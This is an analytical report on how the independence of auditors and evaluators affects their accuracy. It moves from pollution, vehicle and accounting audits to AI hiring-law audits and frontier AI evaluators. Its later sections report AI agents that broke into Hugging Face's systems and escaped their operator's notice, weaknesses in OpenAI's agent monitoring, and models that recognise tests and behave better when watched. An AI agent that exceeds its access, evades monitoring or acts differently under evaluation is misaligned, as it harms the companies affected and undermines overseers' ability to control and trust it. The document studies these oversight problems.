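Plants in the new system also polluted less, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations about six months after the last audits. Nearly all of the fall was in water pollution, and it came from the worst polluters, so the share of readings within the limit barely rose. This makes sense given how the board enforced the rules. It warned plants that it would close them, or had their utilities cut off, in over 70% of cases where pollution was more than ten times the limit, but in under 10% of cases where it was only slightly over. The size of the fall is less certain than the effect on auditors, because it shrinks to 0.11 standard deviations if the most extreme 1% of readings are capped.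 J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, from the research network that Duflo co-founded, describes a 28% cut in air and water pollutants, but the trial found no clear change in air pollution.

The trial cannot show which part of the package mattered most, because every plant in the new system got all of it. Two comparisons that were not randomised offer clues. Reported pollution jumped at the start of the second year, just when auditors began to earn more for accuracy. Auditors also reported more accurately at plants under the old system if engineers had recently rechecked one of their clients. Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts depend on one another. An auditor who hopes to be rehired has reason to be lenient even if someone occasionally rechecks the work, and an auditor assigned at random still can't measure pollution properly for a fee that doesn't cover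 the cost.

Gujarat introduced random assignment of auditors across the state in 2015. India's Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change (2025) has since issued national rules that also require it, but the rules leave fees to separate guidelines, and one clause still refers to audits that a project's owner assigns. If fees again fall below the cost of an honest audit, the trial gives little reason to expect honest readings.

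### Competition among vehicle inspectors

In Chile, private firms inspect cars for a price fixed through public tenders, so they have few ways to compete except by passing more cars. About half of the country's local markets have a single firm. *Competition and Misconduct in Certification Markets* (Barahona, Montero and Skorin, 2026) uses data from more than 15 million inspections of older cars to study what happened when the government let in a competitor.

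A car's chance of passing at the existing firm rose by nearly 10 percentage points. On the emissions test alone, the pass rate rose from 90% to about 95%, so the firm rejected about half as many polluting cars. Pass rates began to rise at least six months before the new firm opened, apparently because the existing firm wanted a reputation for leniency before its customers could go elsewhere. The effect was largest when a monopolist gained its first rival.

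Air pollution near the affected markets rose by about 20%. That figure deserves more caution, because the government mostly added competitors where the number of vehicles was growing, and that growth could have made the air worse anyway. Accident rates didn't change. Drivers have their own reasons to repair faulty brakes, whether or not the vehicle is certified, but a dirty exhaust mostly harms other people.

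Studies in the United States found much smaller effects. An extra competitor nearby raised pass rates by 1.8 points in California and by less than 0.1 in New York. Barahona and colleagues think this is because American inspectors already faced so much competition that one more rival hardly mattered. Other evidence suggests that leniency was common in the United States. *Customer-Driven Misconduct*, which analysed 28 million emissions tests, found that inspectors with more competitors were more likely to lose the customers they failed. In *Discretion and manipulation by experts*, Pierce and Snyder found that the number of results dropped sharply at the legal limit, much as in Gujarat. When the state tightened its limit, more than half of the vehicles that this should have put at risk of failing passed straight away.

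Barahona and colleagues recommend using a tender to give each area one inspection firm, which would lose its concession if it cheated. Ireland, Portugal and Spain already do this. Drivers would still pay the inspector but could no longer choose one. If monopolists are stricter, as the Chilean data suggest, letting clients choose their auditor may do more harm than letting them pay, though the Gujarat trial couldn't separate the two effects.

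### Who pays for credit ratings

Bond ratings provide a more direct test of whether it matters who pays the evaluator. Rating agencies originally charged investors, who want accurate ratings. Moody's began charging the companies that issue bonds in 1970, and Standard & Poor's (S&P) followed in 1974. *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2011) compared the two agencies' ratings of the same bonds from 1971 to 1978. While only Moody's charged issuers, its ratings were higher than S&P's. After S&P switched, its ratings rose until the difference disappeared.

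The average rise was about a fifth of a rating category, enough to save an issuer roughly $51,000 a year in interest at 1974 prices. S&P's ratings rose only for bonds that probably brought in higher fees or whose issuers had more to gain from a good rating.

*The impact of issuer-pay on corporate bond rating properties* (2014) reached a more favourable conclusion about the same change. Agencies that began charging issuers became better at predicting defaults than agencies that charged investors. Perhaps issuers gave more information to an agency they were paying.

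Both results could be correct, since an agency might learn more from its clients and also rate the most valuable ones a little too generously. Better predictions matter more to an investor than a slightly higher average rating, so on this evidence the change may even have made ratings more useful. But better information alone would not obviously explain why ratings rose only where S&P had most to gain, as Jiang and colleagues found. AI evaluators face a similar trade-off, since they need a good relationship with a developer to see its internal data.

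### Enron and Arthur Andersen

Enron, an American energy company, went bankrupt in December 2001, weeks after admitting that it had overstated several years of profits by more than $500 million. Arthur Andersen, one of the world's five largest accounting firms, had approved its accounts every year. Andersen was required to gather enough evidence for reasonable assurance, which is less than a guarantee, that the accounts gave a fair picture under American accounting rules. The accounts were misleading because Enron had hidden debts and losses in partnerships that it kept off its books.

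Andersen knew about many of these arrangements. In February 2001, its partners discussed whether to drop Enron as a client and decided to keep it. When Carl Bass, one of Andersen's accounting specialists, objected to some of Enron's methods, Enron complained and Andersen stopped him from advising on the Enron audit. Enron paid Andersen $52 million in 2000, more than half of it for work other than auditing.

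Enron provided less than 1% of Andersen's revenue, so the firm should have cared more about protecting its name than about keeping this client. But the partner who ran the Enron audit had far more to lose from upsetting Enron than the firm did. Andersen's staff shredded Enron documents, and in June 2002 a jury convicted the firm of obstructing justice. The Supreme Court overturned the verdict in 2005, but Andersen had lost its clients long before then. Exposure destroyed a dishonest auditor's business, as the usual argument about reputation predicts, but the threat of exposure hadn't kept the auditor honest.

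Congress responded in July 2002 with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. The Act created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) to inspect accounting firms, which had previously reviewed one another's work. It also barred auditors from selling most kinds of consulting to the companies they audit. A committee of the company's board, rather than its managers, now chooses the auditor, though the company still pays the auditor's fees.

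Investors seem to have trusted company accounts more after the US Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) began overseeing auditors. In *Public Audit Oversight and Reporting Credibility*, Gipper, Leuz and Maffett (2015) measured how strongly share prices react when profits differ from forecasts, since investors should react more to figures they believe. The PCAOB's oversight reached audit firms at different times, so the researchers could compare companies whose auditors were already covered with those whose auditors were not. Reactions became almost 20% stronger under the oversight. The researchers couldn't determine which part of the new system was responsible, and two of the three had worked with the PCAOB, though it didn't fund them.

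That result concerns trust. *Does PCAOB inspection access improve audit quality?* (Lamoreaux, 2016) provides better evidence about trustworthiness. It compares foreign auditors whom the PCAOB could inspect with those whose governments didn't allow it. The auditors open to inspection gave more warnings that a client might fail, reported more weaknesses in clients' financial controls, and allowed less manipulation of profits. The two groups had not differed before inspections began. The two studies suggest that investors' trust rose along with auditors' quality, as calibrated trust requires.

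Inspections have still found plenty of poor work. Senators Warren and Whitehouse complained to the PCAOB that in one year it had found too little evidence for the auditor's opinion in 46% of the audits it inspected. Some of those accounts may have been accurate even though the auditors hadn't checked them properly.

The latest results for the four largest firms are much better, perhaps suspiciously so. The share of their inspected audits with serious deficiencies was 26% in 2023, 20% in 2024 and 8% in 2025. In CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors’ PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good* (2026), George Kramer, a former PCAOB lawyer, calculates that if nothing had really changed, a fall as large as the latest one would happen by chance about once in 14,000 times. The earlier trend would have led to a rate of 14% to 17%.

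Kramer suspects that the inspectors became more lenient. The Trump administration had replaced all but one of the PCAOB's members and cut its budget. Ernst & Young improved most, from 28% to 5%, and the PCAOB's new chair used to work there. Kramer admits that this is speculation, and the relevant records are secret by law. But even the possibility is a problem for anyone who wants to copy the PCAOB. The "auditor of auditors" that Brundage and colleagues want for AI would need the government's approval for its standards. It too could become lenient after a change of government, and outsiders might see only that audits appeared to be improving.

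### PIP and TÜV Rheinland

Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French company, sold breast implants to hundreds of thousands of women worldwide. TÜV Rheinland, a German testing company acting as a notified body, had certified PIP's quality system and examined the implant's design. In 2010 French inspectors found that PIP had been filling implants with cheap industrial silicone instead of the approved medical gel. PIP's founder later went to prison for fraud.

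TÜV Rheinland visited PIP eight times between 1998 and 2008 and announced every visit in advance. PIP's staff hid the industrial silicone beforehand. TÜV Rheinland never tested an implant or looked at the company's purchasing records, either of which could have exposed the fraud.

EU law did not clearly require it to do either. In *Schmitt v TÜV Rheinland* (2017), brought by a German patient, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that notified bodies had no general duty to make surprise visits, test devices or examine business records. They had to investigate further only if they had evidence that a device might not meet the requirements. The court left the question of whether patients could claim damages to national law. German courts rejected the patient's claim, but in 2021 French appeal courts found that TÜV Rheinland had been negligent and owed compensation to many of the women who had sued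 there.

So women with the same implants had different rights depending on where they sued. The ruling also gave notified bodies an incentive to look no further than the rules required, because looking further made them more likely to find evidence that would oblige them to investigate.

The EU tightened the rules in 2013 and again with its Medical Device Regulation, which has applied since 2021. Notified bodies must now make an unannounced visit to each manufacturer at least once every five years and test samples of its products. Teams from several countries assess the notified bodies. These changes directly address what went wrong at PIP, but manufacturers still choose and pay their notified bodies.

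Nobody has tested the new rules the way Duflo and colleagues tested Gujarat's. Frauds like PIP's are rare, so several years without another one would be weak evidence that the rules work. The drawbacks are easier to see. Some notified bodies stopped certifying medical devices, the rest could not keep up with demand, and in 2023 the EU gave manufacturers several more years to get new certificates.

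### How much of this applies to AI

Brundage and colleagues point out that consumer products, company accounts and food supply chains all receive more rigorous outside scrutiny than AI, and that companies routinely show confidential information to accountants, potential buyers and product testers. This is good evidence that trade secrets need not prevent audits of AI companies. It doesn't show that AI auditors would reach the right conclusions, which depends on what they have to measure.

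| What the auditor judges | Is there an agreed standard? | Can someone else repeat the check? | How do mistakes come to light? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factory emissions | Yes, a numerical limit | Yes, within days | A second measurement |
| Company accounts | Yes, though it leaves room for judgement | Mostly, from the same records | Corrected accounts or bankruptcy, often years later |
| The gel in an implant | Yes, the approved material | Yes, in a laboratory | A laboratory test, or ruptured implants |
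| What an AI model can do | Partly, and developers set many thresholds themselves | Partly, with the same model, tools and budget | Someone later gets the model to do more |
| Whether an AI model has harmful aims | No | Not reliably | Possibly only after serious harm |

The Gujarat method could work for the more measurable parts of an AI audit. A second team could rerun a random sample of the first auditor's tests, or check whether a company's monitoring was switched on when the auditor said it was. Brundage and colleagues want companies, donors and insurers to pay for independent studies of audit quality, which could include checks like these. A second evaluation of a model's aims would show only whether the two evaluators agreed, and both might be wrong in the same way.

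Randomly assigning auditors would be harder in AI than it was in Gujarat, where 42 audit firms did much the same job in the first year of the trial. Only a few organisations can examine a frontier AI developer, and each needs time to learn how the company works. Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors for longer periods in such cases.

Another popular proposal, supported by Brundage and colleagues, is to increase the number of AI auditors quickly. The Chilean results suggest that if developers can choose among them, new auditors may compete by being lenient. The comparison isn't exact, because drivers mostly want to pass, while some AI developers have customers who would value a strict audit. Even in Gujarat, there was some evidence that auditors with a reputation for accuracy could charge more. Still, it would be safer to decide who assigns the auditors before there are many of them.

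Auditors in all these industries also have to worry about clients who behave better when watched. Plants in Gujarat knew when their auditor was coming and could turn on their pollution controls for the day. Surprise visits would have helped there, as they might have at PIP. They help less with an AI model that can recognise a test from its content, because the model doesn't need advance warning.

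An honest report is also useful only if someone can act on it. The worst polluters in Gujarat cut their emissions because the board could close them down. Most outside evaluators of frontier AI are not backed by a regulator with that power, so developers might not respond as the plants did, even if the evaluators became as accurate as the reformed auditors.

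## What happened when AI audits were required by law

New York City and the EU have both required audits of certain AI systems for long enough to leave a record. In New York, few employers published an audit, and the city found almost nothing wrong when it checked. The EU's audits are much harder for very large online platforms to avoid, but the platforms choose and pay their auditors.

### What Local Law 144 requires

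New York City's Local Law 144, in effect since July 2023, covers software that scores, ranks or classifies people for a job or promotion. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), employers that use such software must have an independent auditor check it for bias every year, post a summary of the results on their website, and notify candidates in the city. Fines can reach $1,500 per violation per day.

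The duty falls on employers because the city has little power over software companies based elsewhere. But most employers rent their tools, so they need data from vendors, and the law doesn't require vendors to supply it.

The auditor's main task is to calculate *impact ratios*. A group's impact ratio is the share of its members that the tool selects, divided by the share for the group with the highest rate. If a tool selects 48 of 100 men and 30 of 100 women, the women's impact ratio is 0.30 / 0.48 = 0.625. If the tool gives scores instead, the auditor compares the share of each group that scored above the median. The auditor makes these comparisons by sex, by race and ethnicity, and by combinations of them, such as Black women.

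American regulators have long used the *four-fifths rule*, a rule of thumb that treats a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of discrimination. Local Law 144 doesn't set a minimum ratio. The employer in the example could publish its 0.625 and keep using the tool, although a rejected applicant might sue under other laws. A "bias audit" is closer to an evaluation than to an audit in the usual sense, because the auditor doesn't have to reach a verdict.

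### Few employers published anything

In the autumn of 2023, 155 Cornell University students searched the websites of 391 employers as a job seeker might, spending up to 30 minutes on each. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates, and only 11 employers had published both (Wright et al., 2024, *Null Compliance*).

The other employers weren't necessarily breaking the law, which covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or lets it overrule a human conclusion. Two employers using the same software can therefore reach different answers about whether the law applies if their recruiters treat the score differently. Outsiders can't see how recruiters treat the score, and job seekers have no formal way to challenge an employer's decision that it is exempt.

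Wright and colleagues list seven possible reasons for a missing report or notice. The employer may not use such a tool, may not know about the law, may think its tool is exempt, or may still be looking for an auditor. It may have had an audit but decided that publishing the results was too risky. It may have notified candidates by email or post, or put the documents somewhere hard to find. Only some of these are breaches, so outsiders can count the employers that comply but not the ones that don't, a situation the researchers call *null compliance*.

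The compliance rate is unknown because nobody knows how many of the 391 employers used a tool that the law covers. If 10% did, the 18 published reports would put the rate at nearly 50%, but if 60% did, it would be about 8%. The sample also consisted mostly of employers that hire Cornell graduates, so it provides little evidence about warehouses or restaurants.

When the researchers contacted employers through Consumer Reports, 26 replied, and 23 of those said the law didn't apply to them. Another said it had stopped using such tools for jobs in New York City but still used them elsewhere.

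Employers also have a reason to hide bad results. If each day counts as one violation, the fine for not publishing is at most $547,500 a year, while a published ratio of 0.625 could help someone win a much more expensive discrimination case. Wright and colleagues found only nine ratios below 0.8 among the 386 in the published reports. But auditors said in interviews that many, perhaps most, of the tools on the market violate the four-fifths rule. Several also said they had clients who paid for an audit and then declined to publish it. Selective publication would explain the difference, though auditors may also remember their worst cases most clearly.

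### What a good ratio can hide

In *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) collected every bias audit they could find up to November 2024, a total of 116 audits in 44 reports. They found audits for only about 2% of the 500 largest American companies. Two of the six researchers work for the American Civil Liberties Union, which has campaigned for more demanding audits.

In their collection, 53% of audits included at least one ratio below 0.8. The earlier study found only nine such ratios out of 386, but its reports contained about 30 ratios each, so about half of the reports would have included a low one if the nine had been scattered at random. Some low ratios also arise by chance when a group has few applicants, so one low ratio among 30 is a reason to look more closely at a tool, not proof that it discriminates.

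Missing data is a bigger problem. In 83% of the audits, the auditor didn't know the race or sex of some applicants. Suppose a tool selects 48 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, a ratio of 0.83, and there are 20 more applicants whose sex is unknown. If all 20 were women and the tool rejected them, the ratio would be 0.69. If it selected them all, the ratio would be 1.04. Gerchick and colleagues made this calculation for the published audits and found that 70% of the ratios could be below 0.8 under the worst assumptions about the missing applicants. When they assumed that the missing applicants had the same mix of backgrounds as the others, the figure fell to 28%.

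Auditors may also pool data from different jobs and from different employers that use the same tool. In this invented example, the tool treats two groups very differently in each job, but the pooled ratio is perfect.

| Job | Group A selected | Group B selected | Lower group's impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office | 50 of 100 | 30 of 100 | 0.6 |
| Warehouse | 30 of 100 | 50 of 100 | 0.6 |
| Both together | 80 of 200 | 80 of 200 | 1.0 |

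In *Your AI hiring tool passed its audit. That doesn't mean it's fair*, Dunham (2026) reports that a Stanford study found real hiring tools can pass bias audits and still discriminate by race and role. An applicant for the office job in the example would learn nothing useful from the pooled figure.

Using the median can mislead in a similar way, since many employers set a much higher cutoff. Suppose 500 men and 500 women apply, and 250 of each score above the median. The women's ratio is 1. If the employer interviews only the top 100 and 65 of them are men, the women's ratio falls to 0.54.

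Some audits didn't involve real applicants. The city's rules allow test data when there is too little real data, and 16% of the reports relied on it. Gerchick and colleagues found auditors who had generated applicants' scores with a random number generator, and such scores can't show how a tool treats people. One auditor declared that tools "passed" even when it lacked demographic data for the vast majority of applicants. The researchers found no published audit in which that auditor had failed a tool, but clients with a failed audit had little reason to post it.

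### The auditors' view

For *Auditing Work* (2024), Groves and colleagues interviewed 16 auditors and other specialists during the law's first six months. Most of the auditors liked the law's aims but thought it ineffective, and blamed lobbying by vendors and large employers for the law's narrow definition of the tools it covered. The interviews are still the best evidence of how auditors did the work, although only a minority of those invited took part and some of the researchers had belonged to organisations that commented on the city's draft rules.

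Getting data was often the hardest part of an audit. Vendors worried about exposing trade secrets, and non-disclosure agreements stopped some employers from sharing what the auditor needed. One client had no data on applicants' gender, so it assumed half were women because half of Americans are. Auditors also guessed applicants' race or sex from their names, although the rules forbid it. One auditor said that anyone acting in bad faith could easily "pick rows that would give stellar results".

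The law requires auditors to be independent but sets no qualifications for them. Some employers had another internal department do the audit and considered that independent. Many interviewees audited companies they already worked with, and some also sold those clients advice on fixing the problems they found. Sarbanes-Oxley largely bars accountants from both auditing and advising the same client.

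Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, point out that the city's rules also leave auditors to decide how to access a tool, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. Two honest auditors could therefore publish different ratios for the same tool, and readers would have no standard for choosing between them.

### How the city enforced the law

The Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law. In June 2025, its commissioner told the City Council that the department was not expert in AI or discrimination and had received no new resources for enforcement (Mayuga 2025, *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga*). The commissioner also said that the department had received few complaints and took an "education-first approach".

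In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of the department's work. It suggests that applicants could not easily complain, which makes the low number of complaints less reassuring. State auditors called the city's 311 helpline with test complaints, and 75% of the calls never reached the department. Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that one caller was told to take the complaint to the employer in question.

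The Comptroller's staff also rechecked the department's own review of 32 companies. The city had found one problem, while the state found at least 17 potential violations involving audit quality, auditor independence, data and methods, and publication. Even if half of these turned out to be mistaken, the city would have missed most of the rest. The department's staff hadn't used its own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office.

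The 32 companies came from lists that Cornell and the ACLU had compiled of employers with published audits. So the city was checking employers that had at least tried to comply, and the comparison provides no evidence about those that had published none. Wright and colleagues thought the department had no power to investigate without a complaint. The Comptroller concluded that it had this power but rarely used it.

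The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance. It fully accepted 10 of the 13 recommendations, including better handling of complaints and closer reviews of bias audits. But it declined to study why complaints were so rare, to set up a process for finding violations without them, or to investigate all 17 potential violations. Timko and Schmidt's account of what the city refused to do is more critical than DLA Piper's, but they work for DCI Consulting, which sells bias audits and would gain from stricter enforcement.

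### Changes in 2026

Sam Levine, who previously ran consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission, became the department's commissioner after Zohran Mamdani's election as mayor, according to Gibson Dunn's *New York City DCWP Adopts Aggressive Enforcement Posture Under New Leadership* (2026). The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* reports that in the autumn, Levine set out an AI strategy that emphasised enforcing existing laws.

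The department also has more money, more staff and a new research and analytics division, which addresses the lack of resources that Mayuga described. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) lists algorithmic decision-making among the department's priorities, alongside pricing, subscriptions and customer service, and advises companies to make an inventory of their automated hiring tools. Whether employers take more notice will depend on whether the department looks for violations itself, which it refused to commit to under its previous leadership.

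Changes to the Illinois Human Rights Act that took effect in January 2026 require employers to give notice when they use AI and prohibit discriminatory uses of it in employment decisions (Cunningham and Witt, 2026). Local Law 144, by contrast, requires employers to audit their tools but does not prohibit them from using a biased tool once it has been audited.

### Did applicants benefit?

Nobody knows whether Local Law 144 has made hiring fairer. Researchers have no measurements from before the law, and the published ratios come only from employers that chose to publish. Comparing years is also difficult. Gerchick and colleagues found 2024 versions of only 13 of the 25 reports from 2023, and some employers had replaced old reports with new ones at the same web address. One auditor told Groves and colleagues that the law had made clients think about responsible use of AI, which could have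 helped applicants in ways the ratios don't measure.

The law's supporters expected applicants to use the audits to avoid biased employers. But the Cornell students often failed to find a report after clicking through an average of 19 pages, and none of the reports explained the results well enough to guide an applicant's decision.

The law may have affected public trust through news coverage. When it took effect, some outlets reported that companies would have to prove their hiring software wasn't sexist or racist. A reader who believed this would have trusted the software far more than the law justified. Financial auditing has the same problem, known as the expectations gap, and here it appeared before most employers had published anything.

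### The EU's audits of very large platforms

The EU's Digital Services Act, a law on online services, leaves companies less discretion. The European Commission designates the "very large" platforms and search engines, which have at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, so a platform can't decide for itself that it is exempt. Article 37 requires each one to have an independent audit at least once a year, at its own expense. The audits cover AI because the Act regulates recommender systems, the software that chooses which posts and videos people see.

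*Law and the Emerging Political Economy of Algorithmic Audits* (2024) explains that the auditor has to judge with "a reasonable level of assurance" whether the platform met its obligations. Arthur Andersen had to meet a similar standard when it audited Enron. *Auditing Recommender Systems* (2023) lists the three permitted opinions: "positive", "positive with comments" and "negative". Unless the opinion is "positive", the auditor must recommend specific measures and a timetable. An auditor that can't reach an opinion on some point has to explain why.

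| | Local Law 144 | Digital Services Act |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides whether the law applies | The employer, in practice | The European Commission |
| Who pays the auditor | Usually the employer or the vendor | The platform |
| What the auditor reports | Selection rates and impact ratios | Whether the platform met its legal duties |
| Verdict | None required | Positive, positive with comments, or negative |
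| Where the results appear | The employer's website | A public report, which may have redactions |

Requiring a verdict makes it harder for an auditor to publish bad figures without comment. But an auditor that has found a serious problem and doesn't want to lose the client can easily choose the middle verdict, "positive with comments".

Large accounting firms did much of the early work. EY audited Facebook, Instagram and Pinterest, and KPMG audited TikTok. *Doing Audits Right* (2025) also cites EY's audits of Google Search, Google Maps, Google Play, Google Shopping and YouTube. Google is the client for all five, so if EY gave a negative opinion on YouTube, it might lose all five audits. The Act forbids fees that depend on the result and limits the other services an auditor can sell to the platform, but neither rule removes the auditor's interest in being hired again.

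The audit methods are also open to question. *Addressing the regulatory gap* (2024) describes draft rules under which auditors had to consider three risks: that a platform's activities make a breach likely, that its internal controls fail to prevent one, and that the auditor misses it. This approach is familiar to accountants and works well for checking whether a company has a procedure and follows it, but it is less clearly suited to finding out what a recommender system shows to a 14-year-old.

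*Doing Audits Right* examines sampling, which matters because platforms make far more decisions than anyone can check. As in tests of AI models, a small sample can easily miss uncommon failures, so readers need to know the sample size to judge how much to trust an audit that found none.

*Beyond the Checkbox* (2026) studied four reports from the first round of audits, published in late 2024, including those on Facebook, Instagram and TikTok. It looked at duties such as giving users a feed that doesn't rely on profiling them, and it proposes testing the algorithms themselves to strengthen compliance. An auditor can't tell from a platform's description whether its setting for turning off profiling works, but could set up accounts with different viewing histories, switch off profiling on all of them, and check whether their feeds still differ.

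Under the UK's Online Safety Act, the regulator, Ofcom, can instead obtain a "skilled person's report" to help it investigate a suspected failure or understand a risk. The expert starts from Ofcom's question and, like the auditors in Gujarat, works for a regulator that can demand answers and impose penalties. A yearly audit is broader, but a platform can prepare for it.

Even after a careful audit, a positive opinion means only that the auditor thinks the platform met its legal duties, which include assessing and reducing risks. A platform could do both and still have a feed that harms some teenagers.

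## Disputes over the independence of frontier AI evaluators

The EU's platform auditors take fees from the companies they audit. METR takes no money from AI companies, but critics question its independence too, because of its staff's friendships and careers, its donors and its need for access. An earlier dispute over a mathematics benchmark was about money that an evaluator took without disclosing it.

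### FrontierMath

In November 2024 Epoch AI, a research group that measures AI progress, introduced FrontierMath, a benchmark of hundreds of very hard, unpublished mathematics problems. The best models solved fewer than 2% of them. On 20 December OpenAI announced that its new o3 model had solved about 25%, and Epoch AI revised its paper on the benchmark to acknowledge OpenAI's support.

In January 2025 someone complained online that many of the mathematicians who wrote problems for FrontierMath, Epoch AI's math benchmark, hadn't known about OpenAI's role. Epoch AI then explained that OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems, owned them and had access to most of the solutions. Epoch AI's contract barred it from disclosing this until around the launch of o3. Tamay Besiroglu, one of Epoch AI's leaders, said it had been a mistake not to be more open, and that Epoch AI should have negotiated harder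 for the right to tell contributors.

OpenAI had agreed not to train its models on the problems, but only verbally. There is no good evidence that it broke this promise. The released version of o3 scored about 10% when Epoch AI tested it in April 2025. This was lower than in OpenAI's December test, but that test had used a different version and more computing power, so the gap doesn't show cheating.

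Epoch AI promised to tell future contributors at the outset who was paying and who would see their work. It also decided to withhold the solutions to 50 problems from OpenAI. The second change is more useful to outsiders because it doesn't rely on anyone's honesty. If the 50 problems are as hard as the others, a model that solves 25% of the others should solve about 12 of the 50. If it solves three or fewer, it probably learned some of the other answers in training.

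### The case against METR

In September 2026, *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026), an Axios article, reported that some White House officials and AI executives thought the existing safety evaluators were too close to the top AI companies. Critics had singled out people at METR for their ties to those companies and to effective altruism, a movement that looks for the most effective ways to do good and has put a lot of money into AI safety. An Anthropic employee had recently left to work at METR.

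Two days earlier, the newsletter writer SE Gyges (2026) had made a much fuller case in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* It begins with METR's disclosure that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies. METR also works from Constellation, a shared research centre that hosts some of those companies' staff. SE Gyges points out that accountants would generally have to withdraw from auditing someone they had lived with or dated.

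SE Gyges also doubts that METR is financially independent. METR accepts free use of AI companies' models, which SE Gyges thinks is worth millions of dollars. It is also indirectly linked to Anthropic through donors. The main funders of Coefficient Giving, a large charitable funder of AI safety work, are investors in Anthropic. Coefficient Giving's former chief executive, Holden Karnofsky, now works at Anthropic and is married to its president. Coefficient Giving funded the organisation that METR split off from in 2023, and later funded a RAND programme that gave METR $10 million. SE Gyges suspects that everyone involved expected the money to reach METR, but admits having no proof.

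METR has about 35 employees, while Anthropic has thousands and can end METR's access at any time. Anthropic's Dario Amodei compared embedded evaluators to bank supervisors, but bank supervisors work for a government that can punish the bank.

METR answers some of these criticisms on its website. It refuses money from AI companies and their employees, names many of its donors, and promises to disclose any conflict of interest it can't remove. AI companies and safety officials told Curi that the research community has always been small, and that people who have worked at the leading companies are well suited to evaluating their models. That argument serves the companies' interests, but it is partly right, since the METR employee who found a serious flaw in Anthropic's monitoring needed specialist skills that few accountants have.

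Small size is a weaker objection than it looks, because auditors don't need to watch everything if they can choose what to sample. The engineers in Gujarat rechecked only a fifth of readings. METR is also growing, and its *Updates* reported in August 2026 that it had raised commitments of around $71 million in six months. Developers often select the sample, which limits METR more than its size does.

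The donor link is hard to assess. Anthropic's investors could gain if METR evaluated the company leniently, but the money passed through two other organisations before it reached METR, and each could have spent it differently. Still, METR bans donations from people who work for frontier companies but not from shareholders, who may have more to lose from an unfavourable evaluation.

METR's dependence on developers for access is the most serious problem, because a displeased developer can restrict that access without explaining why. The best evidence in METR's favour is that it has published criticism of developers despite this. It faulted Anthropic's evidence in May, and in October one of its employees and a colleague from Redwood Research published several new weaknesses in OpenAI's system for monitoring its AI agents.

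But in May METR accepted Anthropic's conclusion. An evaluator could in theory criticise the details to look independent and still give the verdict the developer needs. METR's record therefore can't show how it would behave if it thought a company should stop training its most valuable model.

The evidence doesn't support SE Gyges's accusation that Amodei told a malicious lie and METR was complicit in it. Amodei cited bank supervisors as a precedent for placing outsiders among a company's staff. Supervisors do work among bank staff, but the comparison is misleading about their powers. METR had said years earlier that nobody should consider it to have "audited" GPT-4 or Claude because of its early pilot tests.

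SE Gyges also suggests that METR hire an accounting firm to examine its conflicts of interest and publish the results. METR would pay the firm, so the usual doubts about client-paid auditors would apply. But a firm that checks hundreds of organisations for conflicts would have little reason to risk its reputation for METR.

### The Hugging Face investigation

After OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026, two METR employees and Redwood Research's chief scientist investigated how the agents behaved. Their 91-page analysis came out in August, on the same day as OpenAI's 37-page report, according to Fortune (2026).

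One of the lead outside investigators is married to Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who later joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation. METR told Curi that Christiano joined after the investigation had ended. Axios reported his appointment on 9 September, two weeks after the investigators published their findings.

METR's reply rules out the worst version of the charge, that someone was investigating a company while their spouse sat on the board overseeing it. The reply leaves open when Christiano and OpenAI began discussing the job, which METR could resolve by giving the date. If they began in September, there was nothing to disclose in August, but if they began in July, readers had good reason to want to know, even if the investigator's work was flawless.

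The terms of the investigation probably mattered more than the marriage. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) explain in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that OpenAI chose the period they would examine, 26 June to 13 July. The two sides agreed on seven questions, one of them at OpenAI's request. The investigation excluded how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked, how well it had investigated the incident, and whether its plans to prevent another were adequate.

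On 28 July, the day before that agreement, METR published a list of questions that a thorough outside investigation should answer. The agreement left out three of the topics, including whether the incident was part of a broader pattern and how the behaviour arose in training. Jackson and Ford (2026), in *The report into OpenAI's escaping models reveals a deeper problem*, called the limits of the investigation "terrifying". They also note that OpenAI had missed chances to spot the agents' activity since late May, a month before the start of the period the outsiders could examine.

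OpenAI deserves some credit. It invited the investigators back twice when they found gaps in the data, let them question nine researchers in some depth, and shared more than a thousand unredacted transcripts. It could remove any non-public information from their report, but the investigators said that, except where the text noted otherwise, it had cut nothing important to their conclusions. Crash investigators don't need an airline's permission to examine its maintenance records, and only a law could give AI investigators the same power.

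OpenAI gave the investigators free use of its models, worth about $400,000, to analyse the data, but paid them no fee. They used this access for the investigation, so it wasn't income like an accountant's fee. Its value was less than 1% of the $71 million that METR had recently raised, so METR could have paid for the model use itself and removed one reason for suspicion.

The most revealing evidence about METR's independence is in a footnote to the report. Wijk and colleagues wrote that METR's work relies on strong relationships with companies, and that they knew a harsh report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in again. They said these considerations "impacted judgment calls" during drafting, editing and redaction, but they stood by their substantive claims. Every evaluator that depends on voluntary access faces the same pressure, whether or not it says so. The footnote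 should make readers trust the investigators' honesty a little more, though it is also a reason to be somewhat warier of evaluations that depend on voluntary access.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

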